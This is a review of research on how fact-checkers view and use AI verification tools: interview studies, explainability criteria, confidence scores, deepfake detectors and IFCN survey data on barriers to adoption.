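Wolfe and Mitra (2024) interviewed 38 people at 29 organisations on six continents for *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking*. Participants saw uses for generative AI in checking the quality of drafts, spotting trends during investigations and teaching the public about misinformation. Their concerns included a lack of transparency, a shortage of resources and uncertainty about rules for using the technology.

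Fact-checkers therefore still complained about transparency after chatbots arrived, but they must have meant something different by it. In 2020 a fact-checker might have objected that a program gave her only a score. A chatbot will give her as many reasons as she likes, but she has trouble finding out where they came from and whether anything was checked.

Interviewers have also begun to ask about more specific products. *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) reports one-to-one interviews of about an hour with fact-checking experts. The interviewers asked what an AI system might miss if it wrote a fact-check from a given set of material, and how useful a particular article would be to a fact-checker. Warren and colleagues focused on what an explanation should contain, but first asked participants which AI tools they had used in their work. These answers are easier to interpret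 than general statements about trusting AI, because the reader knows what the person had in mind.

### Which objections an explanation could answer

The interviews contain several different objections to automated verdicts, and better explanations would help with some of them much more than others.

The objection that automated verdicts come without reasons is the easiest to answer, but the kind of reason matters. The participants in Kyrgyzstan and Kenya and the data scientist at Full Fact all wanted to see sources. A heatmap or a fluent paragraph without links would count as an explanation in much of the research literature, but neither would give them a source to open.

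Many participants worried that software would miss context and nuance. One fact-checker interviewed by Procter and colleagues had checked an author's statement that vaccines can't stop the coronavirus spreading. The statement could mean that vaccines don't prevent every infection, which is true, or that they make no difference to the spread, which is false. He decided from the rest of the article that the author meant the second. The label "False" alone would not show which meaning he had chosen. If an explanation stated which meaning the system had checked, a fact-checker who read the sentence differently could spot the problem.

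The murder rate is a harder case. An explanation could link to the official statistics, quote them correctly and contain nothing false, but the fact-checker would still need to know or find out that one man's victims had distorted the figure. An explanation can show how a system used its evidence, but not context that the system never found.

Interviewees raised two forms of bias. Babakar, interviewed by Graves, worried that programs that score the credibility of sources could silence a minority publication by giving it a low score, even though such a publication may sometimes be more credible than a national newspaper. If an explanation showed that a verdict relied on such a score, a fact-checker could reject the verdict. A participant interviewed by Juneja and Mitra complained that search engines favoured material from Europe and North America over material in local languages. If an automated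 system had this fault, each explanation might cite good sources, and fact-checkers would ​find the bias only by comparing the system's results across languages.

Explanations do little to address objections about who is responsible for the final decision. At the British news organisation, one editor's first question about any fact-check was "who did you speak to?" The organisation normally attributes its findings to outside experts, to protect its reputation for impartiality. A program can't replace those experts, however good its explanations are, because it has no professional standing to lose. Its explanation could help a fact-checker find the right expert or prepare better questions, but the organisation would still have to answer for what it published. The editor said that publishing a mistake while accusing others of disinformation would be "an open goal" for critics.

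Participants also doubted that the verdicts were accurate, and here an explanation is a poor substitute for testing. Dierickx and colleagues found 21 papers on automated fact-checking that reported a measure called F1. It combines precision (*P*), the share of the items a program flags that it flags correctly, with recall (*R*), the share of the items it should flag that it does flag:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

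The scores ranged from 12% to 95.5%. They come from different tasks and old systems, so they don't measure the accuracy of current tools. But they show why "is AI accurate?" has no useful general answer, and why a newsroom needs to test a tool on its own claims.

"I love my job", said a Norwegian fact-checker. "Don't make it too automated." Someone who enjoys finding things out may not want a machine to do it, even if its verdicts are always right and perfectly explained.

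### How far to trust the answers

The samples are small and mostly self-selected. Micallef and colleagues recruited six participants through the IFCN mailing list. They then sent around 150 emails in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and recruited nobody. Another 250 emails over the summer brought in twelve. Juneja and Mitra found people through Twitter and existing contacts, then asked them to recommend others. Fact-checkers who give up an hour or more for an interview may have stronger opinions about technology than those who don't respond.

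The studies also overlap, since people from Full Fact took part in its own research and in the interviews by Graves, by Juneja and Mitra, and by Procter and colleagues. The Nordic researchers belonged to the same project as the organisations they studied and were planning to build tools for them. Several of these studies report that fact-checkers want people to stay in charge, but this agreement comes partly from the same small group, which includes organisations that had already spent years thinking about automation.

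A bigger weakness is that interviewees could endorse transparency without giving anything up for it. Participants in these studies never had to choose between an opaque tool that was right 99% of the time and a transparent one that was right 90% of the time, or say how many extra minutes per claim an explanation would be worth. A fact-checker could sincerely say that she needs to know how a tool works, but still use an opaque one when she is busy because it is fast. She could also be given explanations and never read them.

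The few figures on actual use suggest that fact-checkers' attitudes toward automation predict their use of it poorly. Fact-checkers say they welcome tools that find claims, but an editor at *The Washington Post* told Juneja and Mitra that a service sending out claims worth checking had helped "maybe 10 times in the last few years". The data scientist at Full Fact thought his colleagues had published two or three fact-checks in recent months from claims that one of its tools had found. Nordic fact-checkers, by contrast, complained that Facebook's queue was opaque but kept using it.

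Micallef and colleagues acknowledged that people's accounts of their own work may be inaccurate, and suggested direct observation as a check. Procter and colleagues had planned to observe fact-checkers at work, but the pandemic made that impossible, so they held interviews instead.

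## What fact-checkers want an explanation to contain

Fact-checkers in the earlier interviews often wanted automated tools to show their reasoning, but few described what they would need to see. The interviews that Warren and colleagues published in 2025 are much more detailed on this point. The ten participants mostly wanted material they could check themselves, such as the documents behind a verdict, the searches that found them and the reason for any doubt. Yet several were already using detectors that supply little or none of this.

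### The interviews and their limits

Warren and colleagues advertised for interviewees on Twitter and LinkedIn, at the international fact-checking conference GlobalFact, and through the mailing lists of IFCN and Hacks/Hackers, a network for journalists and programmers. They received more than 200 bogus responses, which they identified from incoherent answers, broken portfolio links and forms completed implausibly fast. Only 31 responses were genuine, and ten of those respondents gave interviews in June or July 2024. Several major election campaigns were under way at the time, which may have kept some of the busiest fact-checkers from taking part.

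Three of the ten worked in Poland, one in both Ireland and the United States, and one each in Argentina, India, Nigeria, Ukraine, the United States and Zimbabwe. Eight worked for fact-checking organisations, and the other two were freelance investigative journalists who had done so before. Their experience ranged from two to twelve years.

Each person talked for about an hour over Zoom, in English, starting from a claim they had checked recently. The interviewers adapted their questions as they went. When they noticed that people paid close attention to confidence scores, they began asking how people interpreted the scores. One researcher labelled the transcripts line by line, and the team grouped the labels into themes. No new themes emerged after the eighth interview.

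| Topic | Themes, with the number of participants who mentioned each |
|---|---|
| How fact-checkers decide and explain | Evidence quality (10), deciding verdicts (10), communicating complexity (9), explanations that depend on the verdict (6) |
| Where tools and explanations are useful | Evidence retrieval (8), verdict prediction (8), claim detection (6), communicating fact-checks (4) |
| What explanations should provide | Processes (9), replicability (9), verifiability (9), uncertainty (8), faithfulness (3) |

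These numbers are counts of the people who raised each subject, and those people could disagree about it. The counts also don't always match the text of the study. The list of six people who used claim-detection tools includes one of them twice, and the discussion of faithfulness cites four people where the table counts three. With ten participants, the table is more useful as a list of concerns than as a measure of how common they are.

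The questions may also have encouraged people to ask for explanations. The interviewers asked participants to imagine an AI assistant and say what information they would "want or expect it to provide", and then asked what makes a good explainable fact-checking system. People answering such questions will naturally list what an explanation could contain and, as in the earlier interviews, they did not have to give up anything to get it. Warren and colleagues acknowledge the small sample, the restriction to English and the reliance on people's own accounts of their work.

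### Needs at each stage

Participants wanted the least explanation from tools that find claims to check. They used products such as Rolli, Logically Accelerate and Full Fact's monitor for live debates, and most had given little thought to how these worked. The Nigerian journalist had formed his own theory of Full Fact's tool by watching what it flagged, mostly sentences containing figures or words like "highest" and "lowest". Such theories helped people decide when to use a tool and how to judge its suggestions. Warren and colleagues still see some value in explaining how these tools choose claims, because an explanation could reveal that a program favours certain kinds.

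The stakes are higher when a tool retrieves evidence, but the work is so laborious that participants would accept help without much explanation, as long as they could check the results. They wanted to know which sources the tool had searched, why a document was relevant and which part of it mattered. The American journalist said she would open every source to check that the AI had reported it correctly. ChatGPT had given the Ukrainian journalist wrong answers about public figures in her country. Chatbots have improved a great deal since 2024, but she would still need to open the sources before publishing.

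Sometimes the deciding evidence isn't online. The Ukrainian journalist once had to ask environmental experts whether a number was realistic. To help in such cases, a tool would have to detect that it lacked the evidence to decide and report what was missing. Researchers have paid little attention to this. *Attacks by Content* (2025) notes that much work explains why a document supports or contradicts a claim, but little explains why a system retrieved that document instead of another or judged a source unreliable.

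Participants wanted the fullest explanation when a tool predicts a verdict. The explanation should identify the evidence used, trace the reasoning from the evidence to the verdict, and give the causes of any uncertainty.

Readers also need reasons for a verdict. The director of a Polish organisation said "it would be censorship" if a big company used software to label posts true or false without explanation.

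The explanation readers need also depends on the verdict. For a false claim, fact-checkers show how they know it is false and often where the error came from, such as a misquotation. For a misleading one, they explain what it leaves out. Some fact-checkers abandon claims they cannot verify, but others publish whatever evidence they have, because "the lack of information is also information". Warren and colleagues observe that automated systems tend to produce the same type of explanation in every case.

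### Why, how and who

Warren and colleagues divide the explanation of a verdict into three parts. The *why* links the evidence to the conclusion, the *how* describes the steps the system took, and the *who* covers the people and data behind it.

Eight of the ten participants said that an explanation must include the sources. Fact-checkers also want to know where to look within each source, so a list of links isn't enough. One Polish fact-checker wanted a detector to give her timestamps and screenshots of the moments in a video where the lips move wrongly, or to mark the edited part of a sound recording. She doesn't always have the time or expertise to find these herself, and she could show them to her readers.

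Fact-checkers need to check whether a source supports the conclusion, as well as the source itself. When language models answered questions about documents in tests of journalistic tasks, they added confident but unsupported interpretations more often than they invented facts, according to *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025). A fact-checker who confirmed only that the document was real and that the names and figures matched would miss such an error.

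Machine-written fact-checks have a similar weakness. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) describes a contest for systems that write full fact-checking articles from supplied evidence. In the organisers' own tests, such articles were much worse than those by experts, mainly because the models failed to build coherent arguments from the evidence. The contest scores each article partly on whether its citations support the text and how much of the supplied evidence it cites correctly. These scores come close to measuring what the American journalist checks when she clicks through to a source, but they don't cover relevant evidence that nobody supplied.

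Participants wanted to know how a tool worked, in terms that a journalist would recognise. The American journalist had used a tool whose makers linked to a 20-page academic paper on deep learning. She gave them credit for openness, but said that "realistically, no one's gonna understand that, at least not journalists". She would have preferred to learn that the tool had searched all of a person's tweets from the past twelve months and narrowed them down with certain keywords. She could then have judged whether the search was sensible, and repeated it.

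Warren and colleagues considered this the hardest request to meet, because language models don't reason the way fact-checkers do. Part of it has since become easier, because AI agents now run searches and open pages as separate actions that ordinary software can log. The log would give the American journalist her keywords and dates, but it would not show why the model reached the verdict "false" after reading the pages.

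Seven participants wanted to know about the *who*, and above all where the training data came from, how much there was and which languages it covered. The training data was a practical concern for the Nigerian journalist, because the tools he had tried did not understand his accent. The Ukrainian journalist also wanted to know about a tool's founders, its finances and how they had tested it.

Most of the *who* is the same for every verdict from a given tool, so it is little help in judging whether a particular verdict is right. It is more relevant to deciding whether to use the tool at all, which Durán and Jongsma would do by looking at the tool's record. Training data is an indirect guide to that record. The journalist would learn more from a company's report that its transcription tool got 30% of words wrong in Nigerian English than from a list of the recordings used to train it.

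### Detectors already in use

Two participants described using detectors such as Hive Moderation, the DeepFake-O-Meter and TrueMedia.org. Fact-checkers felt they needed these tools as AI-generated media became harder to recognise by eye. The Indian fact-checker recalled that early AI images had extra fingers and waxy skin, flaws that had largely disappeared from newer ones.

He also found confidence scores useful. If he was about 50% sure that something was AI-generated and the tool agreed, that made him "a bit more confident as well". A bare percentage would make one of the Polish fact-checkers "more sceptical, not less". He wanted the tool to give a reason for its score, for example that it was only 70% sure because the relevant data came from a scientist whose papers had often been retracted. Two other participants agreed that bare scores were unhelpful. The Polish director pointed out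 that a score does not show the quality of the research behind the verdict.

Both reactions can be reasonable. The Indian fact-checker was revising a hunch about whether a file was synthetic, and a tool with a good record gives him some reason to do so even if he can't see how it works. The Polish fact-checker was imagining a tool that weighs documents. One bad source could ruin that tool's verdict, and he would want to know which one. In either case, the number is worth relying on only if it is calibrated.

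Five participants dealt with unreliable tools by running the same material through several of them or by making other checks, such as looking for a better copy of the video. How much this helps depends on whether the tools make the same mistakes. Take the hypothetical detector from earlier, with its 5% error rate, in the newsroom where one video in twenty was fake and half the flags were wrong. If a second, equally good detector also flags a video, and the two make their mistakes independently, the chance that the video is fake becomes

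(0.05 × 0.95²) / (0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05²) = 95%

But if the second detector always makes the same mistakes as the first, its flag adds no information and the chance is still 50%. Two detectors trained on the same collection of fakes could easily be closer to this case. Fact-checkers therefore have a better reason to ask about training data, which could help them judge whether two tools that agree should count as two pieces of evidence or one.

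Participants also compared the tools' scores with their own impressions, and grew suspicious when a score did not match their feeling that "something is off". This protects them against some bad verdicts, but it also gives a detector the least influence when they need it most, because a good enough fake feels right to them.

Several participants said that detectors felt unreliable without explanations. The Polish fact-checker who disliked bare percentages said that because AI is opaque, people have no reason to trust it "unconditionally". He also said of the systems that "maybe they have a justification, but they do not have a warrant". Philosophers often use "warrant" for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge, and he seems to have meant something similar. Some philosophers, called reliabilists, would accept a long record of correct verdicts as the warrant.

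*SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving things about software or arguments, in fact-checking. It also uses the word "warrant", but in a more specific sense, to mean a record, separate from the verdict, that sets out what the system guarantees and on what grounds, in a form that others can check. Among 121 works, the survey found no general way to check that the evidence a system used logically supports the justification it wrote.

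Kekatos and colleagues also point out that replicability is a weaker requirement than proof. A reader could follow every step of a fact-check, reach the same documents and still find that they don't prove the conclusion. Even a claim that follows logically from the evidence can mislead people.

Another of the Polish fact-checkers felt uneasy about using black-box detectors to tell her readers what not to believe. "They have to trust me, and the tools that I use as well", she said. She used the detectors anyway, which fits the earlier Nordic finding that fact-checkers criticise opaque systems but keep using them.

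### Easy to follow or true to the machine

Participants disagreed about whether an explanation has to describe what the tool really did. Three wanted one that they and their readers could easily understand, even if it did not match the tool's inner workings. The American journalist worried about an explanation that differed too much from those workings and wondered, "Is it hallucinating the methodology?"

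Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility (whether people find it coherent and understandable) and its utility (whether it helps them do what they set out to do). The three participants cared most about plausibility and utility, while the American journalist would not give up faithfulness to get them.

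They may also have been thinking of different parts of an explanation. The Polish fact-checker who wanted timestamps needs the flaw to be visible in the video. If the lips move wrongly at the 12-second mark, she can show that to readers even if the detector based its verdict on patterns no human could see. The American journalist was worried about whether the tool describes its method accurately. If it reports searching a year of tweets when it didn't, she might repeat the false statement in her article, and a reader who tried to replicate the search could get a different result.

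An explanation of a fake can also fail the weaker test. *XPlainVerse* (2026), which introduces a collection of a million images for training and testing detectors that explain their verdicts, warns that existing systems often give fluent explanations only weakly tied to real flaws in the image. A fact-checker who passed on such an explanation would teach readers to look for flaws that aren't there.

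The collection is the basis of a contest, the *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2026), whose organisers name fact-checkers among the people who need to know why an image is suspicious. For each image, entrants must label it real or fake and write two explanations, a detailed one for technical users and a simple one for everyone else. Fact-checkers don't clearly belong to either group. The Polish fact-checker wanted the precise location of the flaw, which belongs in the detailed explanation, so that she could show it to the general public.

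### The criteria that researchers proposed

Computer scientists had drawn up requirements for such explanations before Warren and colleagues held their interviews. Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking*, took seven criteria from earlier work on explaining machine learning and added impartiality from the literature on journalism. They considered whether the designers of ten existing systems had addressed each criterion. None had addressed actionability, causality or chronology.

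| Criterion | What Kotonya and Toni meant by it | What the interviews suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Actionable | Corrects the claim, or points to credible sources that do | Participants wanted to know where to look and what was missing |
| Causal | Uses a causal model of how inputs lead to the prediction | Participants wanted logical steps, which is a looser demand |
| Coherent | Fits what the user already knows, or at least the laws of nature | Participants wanted reasoning that resembled their own |
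| Context-full | Appears with enough context to understand it | Participants wanted it alongside the claim and the evidence |
| Interactive | Lets the user give feedback to the system | Little direct support |
| Impartial | Keeps bias in the evidence out of the explanation | Participants worried about bias in the tools and in themselves |
| Parsimonious | Gives all the necessary information with little redundancy | Participants wanted specific details, and enough of them to repeat the check |
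| Chronological | Reflects when the claim was made and what people knew then | The Polish director checks that data comes from the right period |

Warren and colleagues conclude that their interviews give "limited support" to coherence, causality, context and impartiality. Even that seems too strong for causality, because they interpret causality as following logical reasoning, while Kotonya and Toni meant a model of what caused the program's output. A fact-checker who wants a well-argued case may not want such a model.

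The sharpest disagreement seems to be over brevity. Warren and colleagues argue that an explanation should not leave out details needed for replication in order to be short. This is consistent with Kotonya and Toni's definition of parsimony, under which details the user needs are not redundant. But they also counted highlighted words and word clouds as parsimonious, and a word cloud lacks the detail needed to repeat a fact-check. A better test would be whether each detail helps the reader check something.

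Kotonya and Toni noted in 2020 that no system explained its steps across the whole process, from finding evidence to predicting the verdict. They also wanted a system that could not decide to explain what evidence was missing. Participants in the 2024 study were still asking for both kinds of explanation.

### From "False, 70%" to a usable answer

In an invented example, a candidate for mayor tells a rally that her city has lost half its bus routes since 2019, and a tool returns "False, 70%". This tells the fact-checker the verdict, but not the correct figure or why the verdict is uncertain. The table shows an output for the same example that would meet the stated needs.

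| Part | Output |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Probably false. The city had 84 routes in March 2019 and 61 in March 2026, a fall of 27%. |
| Why | Links to the transport authority's two route registers, opened at the pages with the totals |
| Cause of uncertainty | Evening routes fell from 38 to 18, or by 53%. If the candidate meant those, she was right. |
| Missing evidence | A recording of the whole speech. The candidate's office might also say which routes she meant. |
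| How | Searched the authority's website for "route register", opened the registers for 2019 and 2026, counted the numbered routes and left out school buses |
| Who | The names of the developer and its funders, the languages in the training data, and a test on local-government claims in which 71 of 100 verdicts scored between 65% and 75% were correct |

The fact-checker can now open both registers, recount the routes and call the candidate's office with a specific question. If the office replies that the candidate meant evening routes, the verdict might change to "misleading", and the article would need to explain what she left out. The output also gives the fact-checker most of the sources the article needs.

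This explanation is much longer than "False, 70%", but the fact-checker doesn't have to read it all at once. The tool could show the verdict and the cause of uncertainty first and let her open the rest when she needs it. The information about the developer could go on a separate page, since it rarely changes.

Missing context could still mislead her, as with Britain's murder rate. Suppose a private company took over ten routes in 2023 and the authority dropped them from its register. Every line in the table would still match what the tool found, but the true fall would be only 15%.

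The tool's explanation of its verdict could also be wrong. Software can record the searches, so fact-checkers don't have to rely on the model's description of how it checked the claim. The cause of uncertainty is harder to verify. The evening routes are a good reason for doubt, but the score might have dropped to 70% because the model had trouble reading a scanned page.

### Explaining the uncertainty

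Some of the same researchers have since tried to generate explanations of uncertainty that reflect what happens inside the model. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) present CLUE, a method that explains a model's uncertainty by pointing to agreements and conflicts in the evidence. CLUE first computes the entropy of the three candidate labels, the same measure used to produce the windmill's 31%. It then examines the model's attention, the internal weights that connect words in the claim with words in the documents, and picks out the pairs of passages that seem to matter most. Another language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The original model then writes an explanation based on the three most important pairs.

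Twelve people recruited online ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from an ordinary prompt and one from each of two versions of CLUE. A CLUE explanation came first for helpfulness 73% of the time and for overall quality 68% of the time. Random rankings would have put a CLUE explanation first about 67% of the time, because two of the three came from CLUE. Both versions still ranked higher than the ordinary prompt, but agreement among the raters was moderate to low.

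Raters gave a slightly lower score for overall quality to the version of CLUE that did better on an automatic test of faithfulness. This is a small example of the choice that divided the fact-checkers, between an explanation that is easy to follow and one that accurately reflects how the system reached its verdict.

Sun and colleagues suggest trying the method with professional fact-checkers at work, including a layout that expands on request. Their 2026 experiment, which also tested explanations of uncertainty, used members of the public.

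CLUE explains only the uncertainty that comes from conflicts between the documents it receives. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that missing evidence and gaps in the model's knowledge can also cause uncertainty. CLUE also doesn't check who wrote the documents. It might tell the Polish fact-checker that two reports disagree, but he wanted to hear that the author of one of them had a history of retractions.

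## Surveys and ratings: what keeps tools from being adopted

Fact-checkers might not use a tool even if it gave them every explanation they wanted. It might cost too much, work poorly in their language or do a job they would rather do themselves. Surveys could show which of these obstacles matters most, but they have mostly covered AI in general. An organisation's use of AI to translate documents is little evidence of whether it would trust an automated verdict of "false".

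### Little demand for machine verdicts

For *Autonomation, not Automation* (2022), Hrckova, Moro and colleagues interviewed nine fact-checkers at five Slovak, Czech and Polish organisations in the winter of 2021–22. They then surveyed 24 fact-checkers in 20 European countries about 13 problems drawn from the interviews. The respondents worked for 21 organisations and, by the researchers' estimate, represented about 62% of Europe's active IFCN signatories.

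For each task, respondents rated how often they did it, from 1 (never) to 6 (several times a day). They also rated its difficulty, from 1 ("No problem, I like to do it") to 5 (a big problem with which they really needed help). The researchers multiplied the two medians:

importance = median frequency × median difficulty

Fact-checkers' biggest problems were monitoring the internet for falsehoods and searching for evidence, particularly in official documents, videos and statistics. They also wanted help finding other copies of falsehoods they had already checked. One said this work "consumes about half of our time".

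The interviewees described deciding the verdict as intuitive, and Hrckova and colleagues concluded that fact-checkers enjoy it and have no urgent need for software to do it. The researchers suggested using verdict models in the background instead, to sort retrieved documents into those that support a claim and those that contradict it. The fact-checker would then read the documents and decide.

If fact-checkers like deciding verdicts, they don't need a tool to do it for them, even one that explains its verdicts. But the conclusion about verdicts is based on interviews with nine people. The survey's formula also favours frequent tasks. A moderately difficult task (3) that people do several times a day (6) scores 18, while a rare task (2) that they badly need help with (5) scores only 10.

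In early 2022, most fact-checking organisations probably rarely had to judge whether a video was AI-generated. By 2025, 49.6% of them called deepfakes and other synthetic media a major challenge, according to the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). Fact-checkers probably have more use for machine verdicts on media than on written claims, because they often can't see the signs of AI in media themselves.

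In *Human-centered NLP Fact-checking*, Liu, Das and colleagues (2023) asked fact-checkers to help design the tools, using a method they call Matchmaking for AI. In a first workshop, 22 fact-checkers from nine countries described their work. Twenty of them returned for a second workshop, where they tried eight demonstrations of AI techniques and sketched tools with the researchers. One demonstration, the "robocheck", retrieved information about a claim and labelled the claim true or false.

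The workshops produced 11 main ideas, and none was for a tool meant mainly to decide whether a claim is true. Participants wanted software to predict which falsehoods would circulate before an election, find the right official database or criticise a draft. One American fact-checker wanted AI to find the source of a statistic, but not to give him the answer.

This doesn't prove that they weren't interested in verdicts. Liu and colleagues moved the less novel ideas to an appendix, and these may have included verdict tools, which researchers had been building for years. One of the 11 ideas, an assistant that drafts the short briefs fact-checkers use to pitch a claim to their editors, could also produce verdicts. One participant said that a typical brief includes "what we think the verdict is", so the software would have to guess the verdict before anyone had investigated the claim.

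Liu and colleagues attribute the limited adoption of AI tools to a poor fit with fact-checkers' practices, values and needs. They took this view from earlier work, including the interviews by Graves, by Juneja and Mitra, and by Micallef and colleagues, so it is not independent support for those studies. "Poor fit" could include missing explanations, since showing the evidence is one of fact-checkers' central values.

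Seven participants thought that algorithms were less accurate than people. Some became more willing to use AI after trying the demonstrations, but the researchers were sitting with them at the time, and nobody checked later whether they had adopted any tools. One participant wanted to know the error rate of software that ranks claims. Another said its scores would be helpful once he had used it long enough to set his own threshold. A third wanted it to highlight the words that led to each ranking. A record of the tool's performance could meet the first two needs without an explanation of any individual result.

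### Ratings of a system that shows its steps

In *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild*, Altoe, Pinto and Pinto (2025) built an eight-step system that shows how it reaches its verdicts, then asked journalists to rate it. If missing explanations were the main obstacle to adoption, journalists should welcome such a system.

The system breaks a claim into ten yes/no questions, five written as if the claim were true and five as if it were false. For each question, it searches the web, summarises the top ten pages, merges the summaries into one explanation and answers "yes", "no" or "unverified". A trained classifier then gives the claim one of six labels, from "true" to "pants on fire". A language model writes an article about the verdict, and other software shortens it. Journalists can inspect the questions, web pages, summaries and answers.

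One test claim was that Wisconsin was the last state to start paying federal COVID unemployment benefits. One of the system's questions was whether records showed another state starting later. A well-supported "yes" would refute the claim by itself. But the classifier receives only six numbers, the counts of "yes", "no" and "unverified" answers in each set of five questions, so it can't tell a decisive question from a minor one.

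The language model then writes the article with the label already in its instructions, so the reason given in the article might not be the one behind the verdict. For example, the article might explain that Wisconsin was not last because another state started later, when the classifier had reached "false" by counting answers. The system shows much of its work, but the step that produces the verdict is still hard to follow.

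Altoe and colleagues counted a label as correct if it was within one place of the human fact-checkers' label on the six-point scale. By that standard, their best six-label model was right about 80% of the time on a set of political claims. If claims were spread evenly across the six labels, a program that always answered "half-true" would score 50%.

For the ratings, the researchers recruited 103 journalists through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. About 93% reported fact-checking experience. The journalists read a description of the process, looked at a diagram and a worked example, and answered questions about it.

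| What participants rated | Exceptional | High | Adequate | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 6.2% | 49.6% | 36.3% | 7.9% |
| Transparency | 6.2% | 47.8% | 36.3% | 9.7% |
| Trustworthiness | 6.2% | 55.8% | 31.0% | 7.0% |
| Transparency of source selection | 4.4% | 33.6% | 45.1% | 16.9% |

The last column is 100% minus the sum of the reported ratings. Altoe and colleagues also averaged all the ratings of the process and got 3.48 out of 5, about halfway between adequate and high. The percentages don't quite match the sample, because no whole number of people is 6.2% of 103. They all match a sample of 113, so the ratings may include ten people whom the researchers left out elsewhere.

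Source selection received the lowest ratings, with only 38% of participants rating it high or exceptional, compared with 62% for trustworthiness. In their comments, participants asked for clear criteria for choosing sources and assessing their bias. Participants in the interviews by Warren and colleagues also cared a great deal about where evidence came from. A system can display every page it used without explaining to a journalist why it chose those pages.

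Participants also compared the system's summaries with summaries by human fact-checkers. They found the system's summary more credible and rigorous in 60% of ratings and equally so in another 21%, but judged the two summaries factually aligned in only 67%. If the same people answered both questions, some of them must have found the system's summary at least as credible as the fact-checker's while thinking that the two differed on the facts. Either summary could have been the wrong one, but these people evidently did not treat agreement with a professional as a test of credibility.

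The study can't show whether the visible steps improved the system's ratings, because every participant saw them. Most participants might also have rated an unexplained label from the same system at least "adequate". The researchers introduced the study as research on making fact-checking "more explainable, transparent, and trustworthy", which told participants what qualities to look for. To reduce bias, they didn't mention AI in this introduction, so some participants may have rated the process without thinking much about whether they would trust a machine.

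Participants also didn't use the system on a claim of their own, wait the 15 or 16 minutes it took to process each claim, or decide whether to publish the result under their own names. Their ratings measure their impressions of the design, which are useful to its designers but provide little evidence of whether fact-checkers would rely on the system.

The participants' experience is also hard to interpret. Many of the 93% may have meant that they check their own stories or a colleague's, since most journalists check facts but few work for specialist fact-checking organisations. The Duke Reporters' Lab counted only about 450 such organisations worldwide in early 2025. Prolific selected participants by the job they had reported, and Warren and colleagues found that online recruitment can attract impostors.

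### What fact-checkers use AI for

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) runs annual surveys that reach the fact-checkers this report is about. For the report on 2025, 141 organisations in 71 countries responded in February 2026, or 77.5% of the network's signatories. Of these, 53.3% had integrated AI tools into their work, and another 27.7% had tested tools without adopting them. The previous year's figures come from the IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2024* (2025), which also had 141 respondents.

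| Use of AI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research or information gathering | 53.6% | 77.4% |
| Translation | Not listed | 55.5% |
| Producing images, video or other content | 15.0% | 37.2% |
| Writing or editing | 14.3% | 30.7% |
| Audience engagement | 8.6% | 14.6% |
| Other | 21.4% | 14.6% |
| No use of AI | 20.0% | 5.1% |

The 2024 survey's options, "preliminary research" and "drafting reports", were narrower than the later survey's "research or information gathering" and "writing or editing". Some of the increase may come from the broader wording, but the fall in organisations that use no AI suggests most of it is real.

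None of the categories is specific to verdicts. "Research or information gathering" could mean asking a chatbot to find a report, asking it whether a claim is true, or running a video through a detector. The first requires little trust, because the fact-checker will read the report. The other two might require a lot of trust or almost none, depending on what she does with the result.

Other answers suggest that most organisations keep AI away from the final decision. In the survey covering 2025, 73% expected AI to play a supporting role over the next three years, and only 5.8% expected it to take the lead, down from 12.9% a year earlier. When the International Fact-Checking Network asked whether organisations tell readers about significant use of AI in producing a fact-check, 51.5% said the question did not apply to them. Presumably many of them don't use AI that way. But the question covers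 only published fact-checks, so the answers would not include cases where a fact-checker dropped a video because a detector classified it as genuine.

### Explanations among the other barriers

IFCN also asked what makes AI difficult to adopt. Respondents could choose several answers, and the last column describes what a better explanation could do about each difficulty.

| Barrier | 2024 | 2025 | What a better explanation could do |
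|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical or editorial concerns | 48.5% | 54.0% | Give editors sources to inspect, though they remain responsible for the result |
| High costs | 46.3% | 48.9% | Save checking time, but not the price of the tool |
| Too few reliable tools | 40.3% | 44.5% | Expose some errors without making the verdicts more accurate |
| Poor support for languages other than English | 34.3% | 36.5% | Very little if the tool misreads the claim or misses local sources |
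| Lack of technical expertise | 41.0% | 35.0% | Help if it is in plain language |

The list of answers did not include missing explanations, so nobody can rank them against the other barriers. In 2024 only 0.7% of respondents, about one organisation, chose "other". This may not mean that explanations are a minor concern, because people filling in a survey often pick the nearest available answer. An editor who refuses to publish a verdict she can't source could choose "ethical or editorial concerns", and one who can't tell when a detector is wrong could choose "too few reliable tools".

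The apparent growth in four barriers may also be misleading. In 2024, 12.7% of respondents said the question did not apply because they had not considered AI. Without them, the share with ethical or editorial concerns was about 56%, slightly more than in 2025, and every other barrier was also more common in 2024. The comparison is uncertain because the later report doesn't say how many organisations the question did not apply to.

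Another list of reasons why fact-checkers don't adopt AI tools comes from the Nordic interviews by Dierickx and colleagues, which Hrckova and colleagues summarise in five points. Fact-checkers may not know that a tool exists, may lack the time to learn it or the money to pay for it, may not understand how it works, or may find that it doesn't fit their organisation's workflow. Only the lack of understanding is mainly a problem of explanation, and a good manual might solve part of it.

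Ordinary workflow problems can keep fact-checkers from adopting a tool. A Central European organisation tried adding ClaimReview, a standard set of labels that helps search engines recognise fact-checks, to 15 of its articles. It stopped because filling in the fields by hand was too slow. At some of the largest media companies, fact-checkers couldn't edit the shared website. Fact-checkers can also lose tools that do fit their work. They relied on CrowdTangle, a Meta product, to watch pages that repeatedly spread falsehoods, until Meta withdrew it in 2024.

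Surveys will tend to underestimate barriers that organisations meet only after they start using a tool. An organisation that can't afford a tool, or whose language the tool doesn't support, will never find out whether its explanations are any good. The organisations that tested AI in 2025 without adopting it would be the best ones to ask, but IFCN does not report their reasons separately.

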